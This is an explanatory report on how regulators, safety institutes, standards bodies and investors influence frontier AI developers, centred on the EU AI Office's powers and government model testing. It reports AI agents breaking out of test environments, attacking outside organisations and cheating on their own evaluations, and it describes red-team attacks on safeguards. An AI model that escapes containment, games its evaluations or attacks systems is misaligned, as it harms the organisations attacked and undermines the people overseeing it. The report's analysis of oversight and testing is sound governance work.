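# How regulators, standards bodies, professional bodies and funders influence frontier AI developers

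## Which bodies try to influence frontier AI developers, and how influence can be recognised

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, also train such models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

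Definitions of a frontier developer differ. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability alone and sets no threshold, because the frontier moves. A compute threshold is easier to apply but becomes outdated quickly, and California requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

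Governments, standards bodies, auditors, professional societies and investors all try to influence frontier AI developers. The developers have given some reason to think that outside pressure matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

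### The decisions at stake

An outside body that wants to change a developer's behaviour has to change one of a fairly small set of decisions. The developer decides what to train, how to test it and which safeguards to add, meaning measures that stop a model from being misused or acting harmfully. It also decides whether, when and to whom to release the model, and what to publish about it. The two documents that matter most here are the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

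Developers also use their models inside the company, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Rules that apply at product launch don't cover this internal deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish the report the law requires until then. For risks from internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a summary, normally every three months, which the public does not see.

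The gap matters because serious trouble can start before release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who describe the incident, treat release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, so an outsider who gets involved only at release is too late to influence most of them.

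### Channels of influence

Binding rules are the most familiar channel. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fines. In the United States the rules come mostly from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier-AI laws, while Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law. California's Attorney General enforces the state's frontier-AI law, SB 53, according to the bill digest in CalMatters'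 *SB 53* (2025). ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, gives the maximum penalty.

Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that developers give them access to. They influence developers mainly through what they find, because a developer that learns of a weakness in its safeguards has its own reasons to fix it.

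Technical standards describe how to do something properly, and they gain legal force when a law refers to them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a 2026 comparison of the main frameworks, explains that only "harmonised" standards adopted under the Act will create a legal presumption of conformity.

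Pledges depend on reputation, and on auditors where the pledge provides for them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) describes an accord between the US government and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that centres on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

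Professional norms influence a company through the people it employs. Casovan and Sentinella (2025), in *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem*, list guidance, conferences and certification as the tools of professional associations. Investors, customers and insurers have financial influence because they can attach conditions to what they provide. This influence can also be harmful. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors can price risk but more often reward speed.

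| Body | Channel | Can it compel? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding rules | Yes, for models on the EU market | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, with other laws in New York and Illinois | Binding rules | Yes | In California, up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding rules | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Orders to correct; suspension of the service |
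| White House | Vetting of new models; the September 2026 accord | Not through the accord | No legal penalty in the accord |
| AISI and CAISI | Government testing | No; access rests on agreement | None of their own |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract refers to the standard | None of their own |
| External auditors | Checks on pledges | Only as far as their contract allows | An unfavourable report |
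| Professional bodies | Norms, guidance, certification | Only their own members | Loss of membership or certification |
| Investors, customers, insurers | Money | Through contract terms | Withholding funds, orders or cover |

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They conclude that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That seems right for testers, auditors and standards bodies, but it does not hold for the EU AI Office, which can require corrective measures, or for the Chinese regulator, which can suspend a service.

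### What counts as influence

Influence means a change, in any direction, in a developer's conduct that would not have happened without the outside body. An investor who gets a model released a month early and a tester who gets it held back have both influenced the developer.

Formal power is different from influence. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They conclude that in AI, an authority to stop that nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". This goes a little too far, because a developer may drop a risky feature when it expects a regulator to object, and the power then has an effect that no case records. The fact that a power has never been used is therefore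 weak evidence either way about whether the regulator has influence.

Recognising a body's influence therefore means comparing what the developer did with what it would have done, with the same model in the same month, without the body's involvement. The second has to be estimated, usually best from a plan the developer wrote before the body became involved. Rival companies outside the body's reach provide another baseline, but an imperfect one, because developers copy each other. If a law makes one company publish its test results and a competitor does the same to protect its reputation, comparing the two will make the law's effect look smaller than it was. A repair that closely matches a flaw the body found is also evidence of influence, particularly if nobody else knew of the flaw.

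The size of the effect then needs a scale. Five steps run from the edge of the developer's business to its centre:

1. **The body gains access.** Outsiders can examine a model, a document or a test result that the developer previously kept to itself. The model is the same as before.
2. **The developer discloses more.** A system card includes results that earlier ones left out, or an incident report reaches an authority.
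3. **The developer repairs safeguards.** An attack that worked before the body reported it fails afterwards.
4. **The developer delays or changes a release.** The model comes out later, to fewer users or without some function, compared with a dated plan.
5. **The developer changes training or internal use.** It postpones a training run, alters what the model learns, or restricts what staff and AI agents may do with the model inside the company.

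The scale measures how deeply a body influences the company and does not directly measure safety. Fixing one dangerous flaw at step 3 could easily improve safety more than a week's delay at step 4. A body also doesn't have to go through the steps in order, since a law can force disclosure without an inspection.

### An invented case

Suppose a large Californian developer, Larkfield, plans to release a model on 3 June. In May it lets a government institute test the model for the first time. On 18 May the institute reports that one way of rephrasing requests gets past the safeguards in 40 of 50 attempts. Larkfield works on the problem, and in a repeat test the rephrasing succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts. Larkfield releases the model on 17 June, two weeks late, with a page in the system card about the institute's work.

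From outside, this looks like success on four of the five steps. Suppose that Larkfield's internal records then become available. They show that the access was new and that Larkfield had no plan to offer it to anyone, so step 1 still counts as a success. The institute can take credit only for the detail on the system card page, because SB 53 already requires a large developer to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part, and some mention would have appeared anyway. Credit for the repair depends on one log entry. The institute earns it if Larkfield's own testers had finished their search without finding the trick. If they had reported the trick on 12 May and engineers were already working on it, the institute only confirmed the finding.

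The records also show that a data centre fault would have delayed the launch by ten days anyway. The institute therefore caused only four of the 14 days of delay, which is still a real effect at step 4. It had no effect at step 5. Larkfield's staff had used the model since March and kept using it during the repair, and the next training run began on schedule.

### Why attribution is hard

In real cases, the public rarely sees the log and has only the developer's own account. Developers often say, sometimes truthfully, that they would have acted anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A safeguard added shortly after a government test may therefore result from the company's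 own procedures.

Laws raise the same problem when they require what companies already do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but according to the legislature's findings in the Act, the major developers were already doing this voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the more demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Assembly; the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. A company that supports a rule probably has to change less to comply than one that opposes it, so the same law can influence some firms more than others.

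Such laws can still influence developers, though. SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to quietly drop a promise that has become expensive, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The right baseline is what the company would have done next year under commercial pressure without the law, which may be much worse than what it does today. This kind of influence is especially hard to measure because it consists of preventing developers from weakening their commitments.

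Confidentiality hides much of the rest. Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Public disputes may also reveal little. After OpenAI announced the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's process "very productive", while a member of Congress complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" in White House vetting. Neither remark shows what OpenAI would have released, or when, without White House involvement.

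Several bodies also tend to press for the same thing at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, and California's SB 53 both call for safety frameworks, and that SB 53 extends to internal deployment. When a developer that answers to both rewrites its framework, the new text may satisfy both equally well, so it is very hard to tell how much each influenced a change unless only one of them required it.

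Developers also help to write the rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of large developers from 2030, but the enacted version does not. The bill's history alone does not show who was responsible for removing the requirement. But if a company has helped to remove the demanding parts of a rule, its perfect compliance with the rest is poor evidence that the rule changed anything.

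## The EU AI Office: its legal powers and their first use

The AI Office enforces the AI Act of 2024 for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts the office's new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, which the Act calls providers, have had to follow its rules for those models since 2 August 2025, or have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. But the Commission could not penalise violations until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers' behaviour in the year before that date helps show how much a legal duty influences them when they face no fine for neglecting it.

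### The duties of providers

Article 53 applies to every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the provider must keep technical documentation of the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect notices in which rights holders reserve their rights, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

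Article 53 mostly requires paperwork, and a developer could comply with nearly all of it without changing the model. The main exception is the copyright policy.

Article 55 is more demanding and applies only to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as one that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and can seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model enters this class if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models in capability, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

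The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. *Article 55*, as worded on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's "development", sale or use, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Hogan Lovells' table also lists adequate cybersecurity as a requirement. Article 55 does not specify which dangers to look for or how much risk is acceptable.

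### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in much of the missing detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers covered by Article 55. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to examine each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days.

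Developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though. The Code usefully makes a company state a limit and explain it to a regulator, but a company with a high risk limit can follow the Code and release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back.

Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider's duties apply whether or not it signs. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. In guidelines cited by Christoph, the Commission promises signatories increased trust and tells non-signatories to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets fines. The guidelines are not binding, according to the General FAQ, because only the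 Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to treat them as rules.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares lists as its sister company X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

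These choices are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so signing a document that requires one probably changed little for them. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which suggests that it found that chapter less burdensome than the others. A better test would be whether Meta now faces visibly heavier scrutiny than the signatories, and whether that persuades it to sign.

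### The powers in force since August 2026

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. It regards these talks as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

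**Evaluations.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents leave it unclear whether the provider complies or if the office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A warning from the Scientific Panel, called a "qualified alert", can also trigger an evaluation. The Commission appointed this panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). After an alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

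Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), are much more specific. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can access. Evaluators may inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it does not learn which tests the evaluators ran. Safety institutes that depend on a developer's consent have no comparable right.

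Finding suitable evaluators may be harder than getting access. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider being evaluated, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule does not automatically exclude people with such contracts, but Christoph says there are already few qualified independent evaluators, and the rule will probably reduce their number further.

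Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, or that it restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may also request safeguards against that risk. These are formally requests, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine. Recalling a model whose weights anyone can download would achieve little, because people would still have copies.

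The Commission's general power to demand compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for frontier models. The Commission therefore seems to need a completed evaluation before it can prescribe safeguards where those duties apply. It can impose a fine for breaching Article 55 without one.

**Binding commitments.** If a provider offers safeguards during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without the Commission finding an infringement. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its promise. Binding commitments may prove the most productive of the powers, since the developer avoids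 a fine and the office gets a specific change without years in court.

In urgent cases, the July rules allow the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It must find that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that, on first examination, the provider appears to have broken the law. It can then keep a model off the EU market. This is the only one of these powers that could plausibly stop a launch within days.

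The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is larger. The fixed sum applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. Using the preceding year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast. If a developer's turnover has doubled since then, the 3% maximum amounts to only 1.5% of its current turnover.

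The European Commission's text of Article 101, as consolidated in July 2026, sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model, and disobeying a required measure. A developer therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence of an infringement. Commentators disagree about the maximum for withholding information. Christoph gives a lower figure, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore requests or refuse access, but the Commission's text has no such tier.

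Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its power to request information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Although they were titled "Simple request for information", providers could be fined under Article 101 for failing to comply, as with any request under Article 91. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed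 the Code or found another way to do what its chapters call for. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, instead dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date deserves more weight because he works with the kind of company that received the letters, though both dates could be right if the office sent them in batches. A total of more than 30 is plausible if it includes the makers of ordinary general-purpose models, who would have received only the basic questions.

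Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests in two speeches in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that she told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

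The office has also opened channels for people and companies to send it information without being asked. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. A small regulator may learn more from a well-placed whistleblower than from 30 sets of carefully drafted answers.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the office its first major case. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two models, including OpenAI's flagship Sol, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software in order to cheat on their own evaluation. In the second, according to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

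Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about its incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews report, says the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc dates these requests to October, which would make them a second, targeted round after the general one in August. Virkkunen's speeches do not make clear whether the two rounds were separate.

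Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

This exchange is the best evidence so far that the AI Office has influenced a frontier developer. The influence was on access, the first of the five steps. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which provide an unusually good baseline for comparison. The office said these were not enough, used a legal power, and got further answers. Those answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they added.

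There is less evidence for the second step, disclosure. The Commission says that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and that most relevant providers are implementing the Code, which includes sending the office reports on new models. Some of this information may never have been shared with outsiders before, but several of these companies already published system cards, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents themselves. No public case links a developer's decision about safeguards, release dates, training or internal use to an action by the AI Office. The compliance dialogues may have influenced such decisions in private, and the Commission says the dialogues are meant to improve providers' practices.

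The questions about sealed environments could eventually lead to a change at the fifth step, because a company that admits to a weakness in its containment can expect more questions. It would still be hard to credit the AI Office with the fix, because a developer whose agents have just broken into other organisations already has strong reasons to improve its test environments. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's incidents have also led to a lawsuit involving Hugging Face.

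### Does the Act cover a model that has not been released?

Whether these incidents broke the AI Act is disputed, because both happened during testing. The case against the Commission starts with two provisions cited in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the scope of the Act. On this reading, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not apply to it. Constantin reports the views of lawyers who conclude that the Act does not cover testing.

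The Commission's side can reply that Article 55 includes risks stemming from a model's development. The word "development" would have no obvious purpose if the duties started only at release. An opponent could answer that it refers to flaws that arise during development and remain in the finished product, such as corrupted training data. However, the Act does impose at least one duty before release. According to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers, a provider must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

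According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more likely to succeed than a claim that the Act regulates tests directly. The Commission would argue that a company with a systemic-risk model on the European market must assess the risks from developing it, and that an escape shows the company did this badly. The Commission's position looks fairly strong if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU at the time. If the model was purely experimental, the research exemption seems to fit better. The location of the victims also matters, because Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level".

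Internal deployment is a separate question, because a company may use an unreleased model in its ordinary work for months, which is hard to call research. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), drawing on Recital 97 of the Act, states that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system of its own and then sells that system or puts it into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and do not involve a model with systemic risk. The exemption does not protect developers of frontier models, because those models fail the last condition.

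That recital may not settle the question, for two reasons. First, a recital explains a law and cannot create duties that its articles do not contain. Second, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, including the provider's own use there. An American developer whose engineers run an unreleased model only in California could argue that it has not put a system into service. That argument becomes much harder to make if the same model writes code for its staff in Dublin or Paris.

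Only the Court of Justice can settle either question, and only once a case reaches it. Until then, the Commission can keep requesting information, because Article 91 covers any information necessary for assessing compliance. A provider that refuses based on its own reading of the exemption risks a fine. If the lawyers are right, however, the EU's strongest powers will apply only from release, after the developer has made most of the important decisions.

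### Staff, markets and politics

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office employed 145 people in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The small differences are probably due to counting at different times.

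If more than 30 companies did receive requests, the compliance and safety teams together have fewer than three people per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. If it focused on six developers, it would have about a dozen people for each, enough to question a company closely but not to run several deep evaluations at once. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

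Developers can also keep products out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with new Llama models that handle images as well as text, though it objected mainly to data protection law. The threat to leave is more credible from a company that earns little in the EU. A company that makes 20% of its turnover there would lose far more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine of 3%, while one that makes 2% there might find it cheaper to leave. In practice a developer is more likely to release a model late in Europe, or without some of its features. That would be evidence of influence, but it would protect Europeans less than it might seem, because someone could still use a model sold only in America to help attack a European hospital.

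American pressure could also make the Commission hesitate, since most of the developers that the AI Office would fine are American. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". According to the public appeal to the Commission, the credibility of the whole system depends on the Commission using penalties where they are appropriate. No fine under Article 101 had become public by 6 December 2026, and none could be expected so soon, since the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic.

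### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has already been through the first stage of enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which it supervises the largest online platforms directly, much as it supervises model providers under the AI Act. The DSA's duties for these platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. Christoph recounts that cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others followed, and that these early cases led to no fines in the first year. The Commission has since applied the DSA to generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, xAI's model, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

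So far the AI Office has moved at about the same speed as the DSA team. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. Proceedings in December 2026 would come four months after that start, roughly the interval between the start of the DSA duties and the first case against X. Christoph notes that the DSA team had a larger staff, years of experience in competition cases, and a maximum fine of 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's.

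Christoph also argues that platforms that might have treated the DSA as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, and would mean that a regulator can influence companies well before it fines them. But Christoph gives no example of a platform that changed a practice for this reason, so the DSA is better evidence of how fast the Commission works than of how companies respond.

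The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA) suggests that enforcement may be too slow for a field that changes every few months. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. At that pace, if it opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, any fine would come around the end of 2028.

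## AI safety institutes: what their testing changes and where it stops

The government institutes AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have to ask for access to a model, whereas the EU AI Office can demand it. Both institutes began as an "AI Safety Institute" and took new names in 2025. In autumn 2026 the US government renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its published work appeared under the earlier names.

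AISI is much larger than CAISI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100, nearly three times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

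### How a test runs

The institutes' testing depends on agreements with developers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers voluntarily agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test models before release. In August 2024, its US counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering major new models before and after release. A developer that breaks its agreement with AISI risks embarrassment and worse relations with ministers, but not a fine, because AISI relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a committee of MPs was already concerned by news that AISI had been unable to get some of the models it expected.

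The developer also decides how much the institute can see. At a minimum, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers, as a customer would. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the AI Security Institute (AISI) much more access. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the two companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) adds that AISI could use prototypes of safeguards and versions of models that do not refuse harmful requests, and could have individual protections switched off.

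Testers can learn more by switching off individual protections, because developers use several in sequence. One might screen the user's request, another might be the model's own training to refuse, and a third might screen the answer. A tester who sees only the final refusal cannot tell which layer stopped an attack. With the third layer off, the tester may find that the first two do nothing against that attack and that the product depends entirely on the third. The developer can then strengthen the first two before an attacker finds a way past the third.

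No law sets a minimum time for these tests, so the time allowed depends on the developer's launch plans. When the two institutes published their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Testers who find no dangerous ability in a few days have much weaker evidence that the model lacks one than they would after a few months.

The developer normally learns of the findings first, which gives it time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. The institute's government may also see the findings. The public sees what the institute chooses or is allowed to publish, along with the developer's summary in its system card, and that summary is often only a paragraph.

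The developer then decides whether to release the model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could not order companies to hold a model back, but in October 2026 he advised them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### Flaws found and repaired

The best evidence that the institutes influence developers comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published together in September 2025. OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for users. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design, and it later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, an attacker could have used to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate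 the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

This is strong evidence that the testing affected the third step, the repair of safeguards. The product was already on sale, so OpenAI had finished its pre-launch checks and had either missed the flaws or failed to see their importance. The repair came within a day of the report and addressed the same flaws. OpenAI or an outside researcher might have found them later, but users would have been exposed in the meantime.

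AISI's work with OpenAI was broader. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the filters that screen conversations. These also count as repairs, but retraining a filter falls short of the fifth step because it doesn't change the main model.

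Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested its filters for blocking dangerous requests. Before release, they tested several versions on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One type of attack exposed so basic a weakness that Anthropic redesigned the structure of the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. A redesign goes further than a patch because it should also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. This one is a little harder to credit to the institutes than the ChatGPT Agent repair, because Anthropic was also paying private researchers to attack the same kind of filter, and one of them might soon have found the weakness.

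Both companies had an interest in publishing these accounts, which make them look open and careful. But the accounts also contain admissions that a company would be unlikely to invent, and AISI publicly welcomed both. Selection is the bigger problem, because a developer has little reason to publicize a report it ignored. The published repairs therefore cannot show what share of findings led to a repair.

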